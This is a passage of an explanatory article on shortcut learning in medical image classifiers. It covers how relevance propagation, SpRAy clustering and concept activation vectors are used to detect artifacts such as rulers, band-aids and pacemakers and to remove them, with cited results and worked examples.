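# Concept activation vectors for finding and removing shortcuts in image classifiers

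## What is a shortcut, and why does ordinary testing miss it?

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in the space of a neural network's internal values that represents one recognisable thing, such as a ruler at the edge of a photograph. Researchers compute it from example images with and without that thing. One use of CAVs is to repair shortcuts in image classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled examples to assign an image to one of several classes. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training data only because a feature irrelevant to the task happens to accompany the label. This feature is called an artifact. Images that contain it are called biased, and the rest are called clean.

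Skin cancer detection is a well-known example. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) note in *Ensuring medical AI safety* that colourful band-aids appear mostly beside benign lesions in public collections of skin photographs. A network that learns to treat a band-aid as a sign of a benign lesion classifies those photographs correctly, but it may also classify a melanoma as benign because there is a band-aid next to it.

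Nauta, Walsh and colleagues measured that danger in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (2021). In their data, 46% of the benign images and none of the malignant ones contained an elliptical coloured patch. They call these patches colour calibration charts, but they are apparently the objects that other papers call band-aids. When they pasted patches into malignant test images, the sensitivity of a standard classifier trained on this data (the share of malignant lesions it catches) fell from 0.886 to 0.191. The shortcut does not account for all of that drop. A second classifier, trained on images with every patch painted out, also lost sensitivity when patches were added, from 0.839 to 0.512. A pasted object can disturb a network simply by being unfamiliar, which complicates every test that relies on pasting.

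The artifact can also be a trace of where the image was made. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia was much more common in the images from Mount Sinai, where 34.2% were positive, than in those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random positive image ranks above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. Because the pneumonia rates differed so much, ranking images by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The network reached 0.931 on new images from the same two systems combined, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. Much of its success therefore came from telling the two systems apart. At a third system, in Indiana, it scored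 0.815.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital an image came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from either system. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view to mark left and right. Covering the tokens would not have solved the problem, because most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify its origin. The researchers also varied the disease rates. With equal rates at both hospitals, the pneumonia network scored 0.739 on data from those hospitals and 0.732 on data from Indiana. When nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, the first score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. Indiana had only 39 positive cases, so its figures are rough, but a shortcut would produce this pattern.

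Papers on the subject often call such a classifier a "Clever Hans" predictor, after a horse that appeared to understand human language but had learned to read his questioners' faces. He failed when he could not see them. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) applied the name to image classifiers in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. About a fifth of the horse pictures in a popular benchmark carried a photographer's source tag, and one classifier depended on it. Removing the tag weakened the classifier's "horse" prediction, and adding it to a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

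Whether a feature counts as an artifact depends on the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the example of sorting birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds appear more often in front of water in the real world, while a photographer's signature that occurs only on waterbird pictures comes from data collection. Both correlations are spurious if the classifier is supposed to judge the bird, but water would be the right feature to use for classifying habitats. The correlation alone doesn't show whether a feature is an artifact, so someone who knows the task has to decide.

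### Why a held-out test set does not help

The usual check on a classifier is to split the available images at random, train on one part and measure accuracy on the other. This catches a network that has memorised its training images, but it misses a shortcut because the random split leaves the same accidental correlation in both parts.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images in two classes, A and B, and the artifact appears mostly in class B. Suppose also that a classifier uses only the artifact, answering B when it is present and A when it is absent.

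| Group | Images | Answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, clean | 490 | A | 100% |
| Class A, biased | 10 | B | 0% |
| Class B, clean | 10 | A | 0% |
| Class B, biased | 490 | B | 100% |

The classifier that relies on the artifact gets 980 of 1,000 images right, or 98%. Its average group accuracy, which counts the four groups equally, is 50%, no better than chance, and its worst group accuracy is 0%. A classifier that ignores the artifact and is right 95% of the time in every group would score three points lower on the ordinary test.

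Group accuracies reveal the problem, but to compute them, someone must already know that the artifact exists and have labelled which images contain it. The most informative groups are also the small ones, where a few errors can change the accuracy substantially. In a group of ten images, a single error changes it by ten percentage points.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives a toy example in which a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. At least three rules solve this task: judging the shape, counting the white pixels (moons are smaller), or checking the location. All three also work on test images with the same layout, so test accuracy can't show which one the network learned. When the researchers moved the shapes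 to other positions, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned location.

Ordinary training doesn't discourage shortcuts, because it rewards correct labels without specifying what makes a bird a waterbird. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, networks tend to rely on an artifact when it is easier to learn than the proper features, or when the proper features are noisier. Both conditions are easily met in medicine, where an image may show a crisp black ruler next to a lesion with a vague border.

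Geirhos and colleagues recommend testing on data that differ systematically from the training data, as the Indiana X-rays did. A low score on such data shows that something is wrong, but not what. Hiding the relevant part of the image is an easier test with the same weakness. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, trained networks to recognise five conditions on chest X-rays and then blacked out parts of the test images. For all five, the networks trained on full images did better with the lungs missing than with only the lungs visible. Shortcuts may not explain all of this, since an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs can show outside the lung outline, and blacked-out images are unfamiliar to the networks. On photographs of the retina, the same group found that accuracy was close to chance without the optic disc and better with it, which is roughly what one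 would want. The X-ray result is still a strong reason for suspicion, but it does not identify an artifact that anyone could remove.

### Activations, directions and relevance

To find out which feature a network uses, researchers look at what happens between the image and the answer. A neural network works in layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers. Cut the network after some chosen layer and it falls into two parts. The first turns an image into a list of *m* numbers, the image's activation at that layer. The second part, the head, turns the activation into class scores. (In a convolutional network, the common type for images, each neuron of the layer produces a whole grid of values, one per image region. Pahde and colleagues keep only the largest value in each grid, which discards the information about where in the image it arose.)

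A list of *m* numbers is also a point in *m*-dimensional space. Suppose the layer had just three neurons, and adding a ruler to a photograph moved its activation from (2, 1, 0) to (4, 1, 1), a step of (2, 0, 1). If adding a ruler to many other photographs produces roughly the same step, the direction of that step can represent "ruler". The direction can combine several neurons, which helps because several neurons often respond to the same thing and one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A CAV is an estimate of such a direction from images that people have sorted by whether they contain the artifact.

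An activation records what the layer computed. It leaves open whether the head made any use of it: a network may well register a ruler and then ignore it. Relevance addresses this second matter. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method behind most of the results in this field, starts from a class score and passes it backwards through the network, dividing it at each layer among the neurons that contributed, until every pixel *p* holds a share *R<sub>p</sub>*. The shares add up to the score:

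$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

The relevance scores form a relevance map when plotted over the image. Lapuschkin and colleagues made such maps for two classifiers that both had excellent test accuracy on the horse benchmark. For a neural network, the relevance was on the horse and rider, while for an older type of model it was concentrated on the source tag in the lower left corner. The accuracy figures did not reveal this difference. Because the backward pass runs through every layer, it also produces a relevance score for each neuron.

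### The medical test beds

Much of the evidence on CAV-based debugging comes from three collections of medical images that Pahde and colleagues used in 2025, along with a set of heart recordings. Each collection has its own artifacts. To have cases where the truth was known, the researchers also added one artifact to each collection, always in a fraction of the images of a single class.

| Dataset | Task | Real artifacts | Planted artifact |
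|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 (25,331 images) | Eight types of skin lesion, including melanoma | Band-aids, rulers, skin markers, reflections | Black circle, as from a microscope, in 20% of melanomas |
| HyperKvasir (10,662 images) | Disease or no disease in the digestive tract | Insertion tubes, mostly in images without disease | Timestamp in 10% of disease images |
| CheXpert (28,878 chest X-rays, a subset) | Enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) or not | Pacemakers, mostly with cardiomegaly | Extra brightness in 10% of cardiomegaly images |

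The artifacts differ in ways that matter for the methods. One can outline and mask a band-aid, but extra brightness covers the whole image. Some artifacts overlap the lesion, and some resemble valid signs. For example, a network may represent the colour patterns of a dangerous lesion and the natural variation of skin tone in partly the same way.

Pahde and colleagues trained three kinds of network on each altered collection: the convolutional networks VGG16 and ResNet50, and a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another. They tested each network on clean images and on the same images with the planted artifact added to all of them. The false positive rate below is the share of images from other classes that the network assigns to the class with the planted artifact.

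| Dataset | Network | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, artifact in all images | False positive rate, clean → artifact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | VGG16 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.04 → 0.88 |
| | ResNet50 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.02 → 0.85 |
| | ViT | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.04 → 0.85 |
| HyperKvasir | VGG16 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.02 → 0.39 |
| | ResNet50 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.02 → 0.48 |
| | ViT | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.01 → 0.70 |
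| CheXpert | VGG16 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.07 → 0.58 |
| | ResNet50 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.09 → 0.73 |
| | ViT | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.12 → 0.97 |

With a black circle around every lesion, ResNet50's score drops from 0.87 to 0.28, and it classifies 85% of non-melanoma lesions as melanoma. Four in five melanomas in its training data had no circle, and the network must have learned something about melanomas as well, or it could not do so well on clean images. This makes its shortcut harder to notice than that of the toy classifier above, which learned only the artifact. When trained on the unaltered collections, ResNet50 scores 0.88, 0.97 and 0.82 on clean images. When trained on the collections with planted artifacts, it scores 0.87, 0.97 and 0.81, so a developer who looked only at these scores would have no reason to suspect a problem.

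Could the circle simply be hiding the lesion, or confusing the network by its novelty, as the pasted patches partly did? The direction of the errors speaks against this as the main cause, since they run heavily towards the class where the researchers had planted the artifact. Corrected versions of the same networks also recover much of the lost accuracy on the same altered images. (The uncorrected ResNet50 that serves as the baseline for those corrections went through some further ordinary training, and its accuracies with the artifact are 0.28, 0.62 and 0.44.)

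Planted artifacts do exaggerate the problem, because they occur in only one class and so are unusually reliable clues. In an earlier paper from the same group, *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) cut real band-aids out of skin photographs and pasted them into other test images. The accuracy of a VGG-16 network fell from 80.1% to 71.5%. For a planted line of text, the corresponding fall was from 86.9% to 19.1%. The band-aid result is probably the better guide to how a naturally occurring artifact affects average accuracy, although a pasted band-aid can also cause errors by covering part of the lesion. Average accuracy also doesn't show which cases the network gets wrong, and a fall of about nine points is serious if the errors are on melanomas.

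The 2023 paper also proposed the four-step procedure that later studies follow, now usually written Reveal2Revise. In the *reveal* step, software looks for unusual network behavior on particular images or in particular neurons, and an expert decides whether the cause is an artifact or a rare but valid medical sign. Developers then *model the bias* by computing a CAV from the confirmed images and using it to find more biased images and locate the artifact within them. Next they *revise* the network, either by training it further with a penalty for using the artifact or by editing its activations directly. Finally, they *re-evaluate* it by repeating the tests with and without the artifact and measuring how much relevance the artifact still receives. They then repeat the steps, because a network rarely has only one shortcut. Pahde and colleagues took a single skin-lesion classifier through three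 rounds in 2023, for skin markers, then band-aids, then rulers.

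## How are the first biased images found, and what does the expert decide?

Someone has to discover the artifact before anyone can sort images for a CAV. At the start nobody knows whether it exists or what it is, and a training set may hold tens of thousands of images. Relevance maps help, but a person looking through them one at a time can easily miss a pattern. Lapuschkin and colleagues went through their network's maps for all 20 classes of the benchmark with the horse pictures and missed a shortcut for "aeroplane". The network accepted only square images, so they had padded the edges of the others. The padding in aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. They noticed this only after software had grouped the maps by similarity. When they padded the images differently, the network's output changed strongly.

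The grouping method is spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), introduced in the same paper. A network that uses two strategies to recognise one class should produce two kinds of relevance map, so a shortcut should show up as a cluster.

### From a class score to a relevance map

In its basic form, LRP applies one rule at every layer. Suppose neuron *j* holds relevance *R<sub>j</sub>*, and *z<sub>ij</sub>* is the amount that neuron *i* in the layer below contributed to *j*'s activation. Neuron *i* receives a share of *R<sub>j</sub>* in proportion to that contribution, and its own relevance is the sum of the shares from all the neurons above it:

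$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

If *j* has a relevance of 0.9 and received contributions of 2 and 1 from two neurons, those neurons get 0.6 and 0.3. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel values add up to the class score. Contributions can also be negative, and when positive and negative ones nearly cancel, the denominator is close to zero and the shares become very large. Practical versions therefore adjust the fraction. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) used a rule that gives extra weight to positive contributions in the middle layers, and other rules near the input and the output.

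Looking for unusual activations instead of analysing relevance can miss biased images. Anders and colleagues tested this approach on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They put a tiny grey patch on 25% of the airplane pictures, trained a network, and scored each airplane picture by how far its activation lay from the class average along the direction of greatest variation. The scores separated pictures with the patch from those without it hardly better than chance, with an AUC just above 0.5. In a second version, the researchers put the patch on pictures of all kinds and relabelled them as airplanes. The scores then separated the relabelled pictures from the real airplanes perfectly, because a frog labelled "airplane" differs from real airplanes in much more than the patch. Relevance could do better than activations because it reflects what the prediction depended on, but the researchers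 did not run SpRAy on these pictures, so the experiment shows only the weakness of one activation-based method.

### SpRAy step by step

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe the procedure in detail. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Choose a class, compute a relevance map for each of its images, and shrink the maps to a common size.
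2. Build a similarity graph, in which each image has links to the few images whose maps are closest to its own. For images *i* and *j* with maps *h<sub>i</sub>* and *h<sub>j</sub>*, the strength of the link is

$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where σ controls how quickly similarity fades with distance.

3. Collect the strengths in a matrix *S* and compute the graph's Laplacian, *L* = *I* − *D*<sup>−1</sup>*S*. Here *I* is the identity matrix, and *D* is a diagonal matrix that holds the sum of each image's link strengths.
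4. Find the eigenvectors of *L* with the smallest eigenvalues and write them side by side as columns. Row *i* is now a short description of image *i*. The rows together are the spectral embedding.
5. Run an ordinary clustering algorithm on the rows, and draw them on a plane with t-SNE or UMAP, two programs that try to keep similar items close together.
6. Look at the images and relevance maps in each cluster.

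Suppose a class has four images. Images 1 and 2 have similar maps and a link of strength 1, as do images 3 and 4, and there are no other links. Each image's links add up to 1, so the Laplacian is *L* = *I* − *S*, and its eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. The number of zeros always equals the number of groups that have no links between them. The eigenvectors for the two zeros can be chosen as (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). As columns, they give images 1 and 2 the coordinates (1, 0) and images 3 and 4 the coordinates (0, 1), which any clustering algorithm can separate. If images 2 and 3 also have a weak link of 0.1, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.09, 1.91 and 2. The large gap between the second and third eigenvalues, called the eigengap, still indicates two groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues used eigengaps to decide which classes to examine more closely.

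For the older classifier that depended on the source tag, SpRAy grouped the horse pictures into four clusters. In one, the relevance lay on the horse and rider, and in another on wooden hurdles and similar surroundings. The other two both showed the source tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones, presumably because the tag ends up in different places when the maps are resized to a common shape.

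Inspecting eigenvalues class by class is practical for 20 classes but not for the 1,000 in ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. Anders and colleagues therefore ranked the classes by a separability score, which compares the distances between clusters with the spread within them. They checked the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest and 63 random ones by eye, using their own judgment of what counted as a shortcut. A high score was a good sign of a possible shortcut, but a low score did not rule one out.

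They also tested SpRAy on shortcuts they had planted themselves. They trained ten networks to recognise handwritten digits, each time colouring 20% of the images of a different digit. SpRAy separated the coloured images from the white ones well for six of the ten digits. In some of the other cases the network had barely learned to use the colour, so there was little to find. But for the digit 8, SpRAy found no problem even though the network often mistook coloured versions of other digits for an 8. Finding nothing with SpRAy is therefore only weak evidence that a network has no shortcuts.

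### Why rulers form a cluster only in a hidden layer

Two pixel maps count as similar only if their relevance lies in the same places. Comparing them therefore works well for the black circle that Pahde and colleagues inserted into melanoma images, because the circle always surrounds the lesion. When they clustered the pixel maps of their ResNet50 network, the images with circles formed a separate group. A ruler can lie almost anywhere in the picture, and the images with rulers were scattered across the whole plot.

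Suppose we divide each of two images into four regions, and all the relevance falls on a ruler, which is in the top left of one image and the bottom right of the other. The relevance maps are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Cosine similarity is 1 for lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, so the similarity of these maps is 0. Now consider a hidden layer with one neuron that responds to rulers and one that responds to lesions. If we keep only the largest relevance value that each neuron receives anywhere in the image, both images might give (0.8, 0.2). Their similarity is then 1, because these values measure how much rulers and lesions mattered, regardless of their position.

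When Pahde and colleagues did this with the relevance scores after the third of ResNet50's four blocks of layers, the rulers formed a cluster, and the cluster for the black circle became more varied. In another analysis of the melanoma images, they found a second cluster with a different type of black circle, which was presumably already in the collection.

The layer that gives the clearest clusters varies, and it is not always a deep one. Anders and colleagues found that the "laptop" class separated best at the pixel level, because one cluster showed the same computer-generated laptop from the same angle on a white background. Mountain bike pictures with a grey border and a watermark also stood out most clearly at the pixel level, while the fourth layer was best for "swimming trunks". Delzer and Bender got the clearest clusters from an intermediate layer when the artifact was background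 brightness, but more complex features usually required one of the last two layers they tried. They found no way to choose the layer except trial and error.

### Searching among neurons and strategies

The relevance scores for a layer form a table with a row for each image and a column for each neuron. SpRAy compares the rows. Pahde and colleagues also compared the columns, treating two neurons as similar if they matter for the same images. They plotted the neurons in two dimensions with UMAP and looked for groups far from the rest. The images in which such a group's neurons received the most relevance show what the group responds to. For melanoma, one outlying group responded to rulers and another to a bluish tint. The approach assumes that several neurons in the network respond to the same thing and can therefore form a group.

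*DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to search for outlying neurons without a dataset. For each neuron, software generates an image that activates it as strongly as possible and records how strongly the other neurons respond. Neurons that respond to one another's images count as similar. In Pahde and colleagues' melanoma network, the method found outlying neurons for rulers and for white hair. DORA examines only activations, so it can show that a network detects hair, but not that its predictions depend on hair.

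*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023) introduced prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), which describe a network's usual and rare strategies for reaching a prediction. The method works on a trained network without changing it. It takes the rows of the relevance table for one class and fits a Gaussian mixture, which describes them as a few overlapping clouds of points. The centre of each cloud is a prototype, which represents one whole strategy and lists how much relevance each neuron typically receives when the network uses it. Some earlier methods instead used the word "prototype" for a typical part of an image. The developer sees example images for each PCX prototype beside the neurons that matter most for it.

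### Which method found which artifact?

The table compares three of these methods on the artifacts that Pahde and colleagues analysed with all three. It includes the heart recordings. The researchers replaced the first second of one of the twelve channels with a constant high value in half of the recordings from patients with a thickened left ventricle.

| Artifact and network | Clusters of images (SpRAy, hidden layer) | Clusters of neurons (by relevance) | PCX |
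|---|---|---|---|
| Black circle, ResNet50 | Outlier | Outlier | Own prototype |
| Timestamp, ResNet50 | Outlier | Coherent group, not a clear outlier | Own prototype |
| Brightness, VGG16 | Outlier | Not found | Own prototype |
| Constant signal in heart recordings, XResNet50 | Coherent group, not an outlier | Outlier | Own prototype |
| Insertion tube, VGG16 | Coherent group, not an outlier | Coherent group, not an outlier | Own prototype |
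| Pacemaker, VGG16 | Outlier | Outlier | No clear prototype |

In the unaltered skin photographs, SpRAy applied to hidden relevance found rulers among the melanomas, band-aids among ordinary moles, and reflections and skin markers among benign keratoses, which are harmless growths. Clustering the neurons also found rulers, band-aids and reflections. The network used the same ruler neurons for melanoma and benign keratosis. PCX showed that one strategy for recognising moles relied on red skin.

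A dominant artifact can look like normal behaviour. Half of the heart recordings in the class had the constant signal, so there was no majority from which they could stand out as outliers. They formed a cluster that did not look unusual. PCX does not depend on rarity, and one of its prototypes covered exactly 50% of the test recordings in the class and gave high relevance to two neurons that responded to the constant signal. Similarly, the images with insertion tubes formed an unremarkable group, but PCX produced a prototype whose example images all had a tube. A developer who inspects only the outliers may therefore miss the shortcuts that affect the most images.

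With PCX, no single prototype for enlarged hearts stood out as the pacemaker strategy, because a neuron that seemed to respond to pacemakers had high relevance in all of them. Brightness was hard to find by searching among neurons, because a neuron's example images don't make it obvious that they share brightness. In vision transformers, neurons in the last layer can have negative as well as positive activations, so a strong activation doesn't simply mean that a feature is present. For the ViT trained on X-rays with the planted brightness, SpRAy and PCX found the artifact, but clustering the neurons did not.

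Every artifact in the table appeared with at least one method. That is encouraging, but the researchers knew which artifacts they had planted and which real ones to expect. They show examples of successful searches but do not count how many harmless clusters someone would have to inspect before finding an artifact.

### What the expert has to judge

A cluster shows that the network treats some images differently from others, and that difference may be reasonable. In Anders and colleagues' analysis of "swimming trunks", the two most separable clusters contained ordinary pictures of swimming trunks, so software that flagged the most separable cluster would have flagged a valid strategy. The shortcut was in the cluster that ranked third out of 32, where every picture showed a man's upper body.

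The expert decides whether the feature that the images share is a legitimate reason for the prediction. A shortcut stays in the network if the expert accepts it, but if the expert rejects a rare but valid strategy, the developers will train the network to ignore a real sign of disease, and it will perform worse on patients who have that sign. Pahde and colleagues recommend that model developers and medical specialists make the decision together.

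Timestamps are easy to identify as artifacts, since no disease produces one. The bluish tint in the melanoma images is harder to judge. Pahde and colleagues list it as an artifact, and a tint over the whole photograph could well come from the camera or the lighting. But dermatologists count a blue-white veil over part of a lesion as a sign of melanoma, so an expert would have to check whether the blue is confined to the lesion or covers the whole photograph. If the same neurons respond to both the tint and the veil, neither "valid" nor "artifact" is quite the right label.

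Skin markers carry medical information, because a dermatologist considered the spot worth marking, but the ink has no effect on whether the lesion is malignant. A network that uses the ink is relying on the judgement of the doctor it should be helping, and it can't do that when a lesion is unmarked. The expert also can't assume that a marker always indicates cancer. Pahde and colleagues describe markers as typical of malignant lesions, but the cluster they found was in a benign class.

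Whether a pacemaker should count as an artifact depends on what the classifier is for. A pacemaker is evidence of heart disease, and patients with enlarged hearts have one more often. It would be a sensible clue if the goal were to detect an enlarged heart from anything in the X-ray. Pahde and colleagues treat it as an artifact, which makes sense if the classifier should judge the heart itself. Patients with a pacemaker are already under a cardiologist's care. A classifier is more useful for patients whose enlarged hearts nobody has noticed, and they probably don't have pacemakers.

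### How accurate are the clusters?

Delzer and Bender tested whether SpRAy can label a whole dataset. Many correction methods need to know which images contain the artifact, and the researchers knew of no broadly applicable alternative to SpRAy except labelling by hand. To make the test difficult, they limited most of their datasets to 1,000 images for training and validation, half in each class. In the symmetric versions, each class had 490 images that fitted the shortcut and 10 that contradicted it. In the asymmetric versions, half the images in one class had the feature, and only the other class had a group of 10. A collection of ovarian follicle images was too small to rearrange, so they used it as it was.

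The table shows the results for the smallest groups, which matter most for correcting a shortcut. "Share correct" is the share of images assigned to a group that had the right artifact label.

| Dataset | Feature that accompanies the label | Images assigned to the smallest groups | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | Background brightness | 10 and 11 | 100% and 82% |
| Squares, asymmetric | Background brightness | 9 | 100% |
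| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | Opacity of a watermark | 30 and 12 | 20% and 58% |
| CelebA Smiling, asymmetric | Opacity of a watermark | No usable labels | – |
| CelebA Blond, both versions | Gender | No usable labels | – |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | Colour cast of the hospital's images | 11 (one class only) | 73% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | Colour cast of the hospital's images | 11 | 82% |
| Follicles | Size of the follicle | 92 and 145 | 76% and 63% |

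The labels were nearly perfect on Squares, a synthetic dataset of small red squares on plain backgrounds, but much worse on CelebA Smiling, where the task was to tell whether a celebrity is smiling. Of the 30 unsmiling faces that the clusters marked as having an opaque watermark, only six had one. About 96% of all the labels for this dataset were correct, but giving every image the label typical of its class would have been correct for 98%, even though that method finds no exceptions.

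These cases were hard for several reasons. Ten images may be too few to form a recognisable cluster, especially if they differ in other ways. Every CelebA Smiling picture had a watermark, and only its opacity varied. Gender is a combination of many features, including hairstyle, beard, makeup and face shape. The network also depended less on gender than on the watermark. In the symmetric versions, its worst group accuracy was 38% for blond hair, where the shortcut was gender, and 7% for smiling, where it was the watermark. SpRAy can only separate strategies that the network uses, so it has less to find when the network depends less on a shortcut.

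Sometimes the clusters formed around other features. In CelebA Blond, the images often grouped by background colour instead of gender. In Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of tissue with or without breast cancer, a few images from one hospital had a black bar across part of the picture. These images all happened to be in the same class, and they stood out so much that the researchers could not find the groups with different colour casts. The background and the bar may also have been shortcuts, which SpRAy is meant to find, but Delzer and Bender could not check because they had no labels for these features.

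The researchers tried four clustering algorithms to draw the cluster boundaries, but the results were almost never usable. Only DBSCAN occasionally produced acceptable groups. For the labels in the table, they outlined the clusters by hand on the plots. This took some interpretation, since UMAP tended to split the largest group and t-SNE often showed a gradual transition with no clear boundary. Clearer heatmaps did not reliably lead to better clusters.

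This took extensive tuning by people who knew which feature they were looking for, and Delzer and Bender doubt that someone without that knowledge could have got the same results. Correction methods generally worked less well with these labels than with the true ones.

Finding a first set of biased images is easier than labelling all of them. Only 10 of the 500 unsmiling faces (2%) had an opaque watermark, compared with 6 of the 30 faces in the cluster (20%). An expert could look through those 30 pictures in a few minutes and keep the right six, provided they realised that the watermark's opacity was what mattered.

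## How is a concept activation vector computed from the confirmed images?

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced CAVs in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, before CAVs were used against shortcuts. They wanted to find out whether a network's predictions depend on concepts that people recognise, such as stripes when it identifies zebras. They defined each concept with a set of pictures that showed it and a set of random pictures. They fitted a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations, and took the direction perpendicular to its boundary as the CAV. The pictures did not have to come from the training data, and the method did not change the network.

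For an artifact, the confirmed biased images take the place of the concept pictures:

1. Choose a layer of the trained network.
2. Run the biased images and a set of clean images through the network up to that layer, and record their activations.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations.
4. Use its weights as the CAV.

The linear classifier gives an activation *a* the score *h*<sup>⊤</sup>*a* + *b*, where *h* holds one weight for each neuron and *b* is a constant. A positive score means "biased" and a negative one means "clean". The vector *h* is perpendicular to the boundary where the score is zero, so a step along *h* raises the score more than a step of the same length in any other direction.

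The most common choice is a linear support vector machine (SVM). With labels *t<sub>i</sub>* of +1 for biased and −1 for clean images, fitting it means solving

$$\min_{h,\,b}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\bigl(0,\; 1 - t_i(h^\top a_i + b)\bigr) + \lambda \lVert h \rVert$$

The first term is zero for an image on the correct side whose score has an absolute value of at least 1, and it grows steadily the further an image falls short of this. The second term keeps the weights small, which leaves a wide gap between the two sets of images. λ controls the balance between the terms. Logistic, ridge and lasso regression use other loss functions but also produce one weight per neuron. The vectors from all four methods are classifier CAVs, which Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) call "filter-CAVs" in *Navigating Neural Space*.

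### Pooling and the choice of layer

Kim and colleagues joined all the values in a convolutional layer's grids into one list. In VGG16's last convolutional layer, each of the 512 neurons has a 14 × 14 grid for an image of the standard size, so the list has 100,352 numbers. For the medical images, Pahde and colleagues kept only the largest value in each grid, which would shorten this layer's list to 512 numbers.

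The shorter list no longer depends on where in the image the artifact lies, and it leaves fewer weights to fit. With more weights than images, a linear classifier can almost always separate two sets of images perfectly, including sets chosen at random. Even 512 weights may outnumber the confirmed images, so perfectly separating the images used for fitting means little. Kim and colleagues warn that a random set of images will also yield a CAV. They measured their classifiers' accuracy on held-out images and typically repeated the fitting 500 times with different random images to check whether the results were consistent. A vector can pass both checks and still represent the wrong concept.

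Taking the average of each grid instead of the maximum also removes the position, but it weakens small features. If a neuron responds to a ruler with a value of 8 in one of its 196 positions and 0 everywhere else, the maximum is 8 and the average is about 0.04. Averaging should weaken an artifact less if it covers the whole image, as extra brightness does. Pooling over the neurons instead keeps the positions, but the vector then no longer records which neurons responded.

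The best layer depends on the artifact. Kim and colleagues found that linear classifiers could recognise colours from almost any layer, but were more accurate for objects and people in later layers. Similarly, in medical images, Pahde and colleagues could detect pacemakers with CAVs from layers close to the output, but not from early layers. They used the activations after the third of ResNet50's four blocks for rulers, and those of the tenth of VGG16's 13 convolutional layers for pacemakers. They treat the layer as a setting to tune, but there may be no layer in which a straight boundary perfectly separates the biased images from the rest. A poor choice can also increase entanglement, the overlap between the artifact's direction and that of a valid feature.

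### Why both sets should come from the same class

For an artifact, the clean images should come from the same collection as the confirmed images, and preferably from the same class. Every confirmed image of a ruler, for example, is also a photograph of skin, so the most obvious difference from a set of random pictures would be the skin.

Suppose a layer has two neurons. A ruler adds (1, 0) to the activation, and a melanoma adds (0, 2). If all the biased images are melanomas with rulers and all the clean ones are harmless moles without rulers, their average activations are (1, 2) and (0, 0). The direction from the clean average to the biased one is (1, 2), which is 63 degrees away from the ruler's direction and closer to the melanoma's. A developer who suppressed it would remove much of the evidence the network needs to recognize melanomas. If half of the clean images are melanomas, the difference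 between the averages is (1, 1), which is still 45 degrees off. The difference equals the ruler's direction, (1, 0), only when all the clean images are melanomas too.

This problem is likely to arise by default, because an artifact causes a shortcut precisely when it is more common in one class than in the others. In the labels that Pahde and colleagues used for the skin photographs, band-aids occur only beside ordinary moles. If the clean images came from all eight classes, the CAV for "band-aid" would partly represent "ordinary mole". The affected class usually has plenty of suitable clean images. For example, four in five melanomas in the altered collection had no black circle.

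When an artifact occurs in several classes, the developer can instead give both sets the same mix of classes, so that class differences cancel when one average is subtracted from the other. Neither approach separates the artifact from features that tend to appear with it within a class, such as lesion size if dermatologists mostly placed rulers beside large melanomas.

### Why a classifier's weights can point away from the artifact

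Even with well-chosen images, a classifier CAV can point in the wrong direction. Suppose the activation of an image is

$$a = t\,(1, 0) + e\,(1, 1)$$

where *t* is 1 if the image contains the artifact and 0 if it doesn't, and *e* is something unrelated that varies from image to image, perhaps the lighting. The artifact affects only the first neuron, so its true direction is (1, 0). The lighting affects both neurons equally. Six images might look like this:

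| Image | *t* | *e* | Activation | First number minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 1 | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Clean | 0 | 2 | (2, 2) | 0 |
| Clean | 0 | 3 | (3, 3) | 0 |
| Biased | 1 | 1 | (2, 1) | 1 |
| Biased | 1 | 2 | (3, 2) | 1 |
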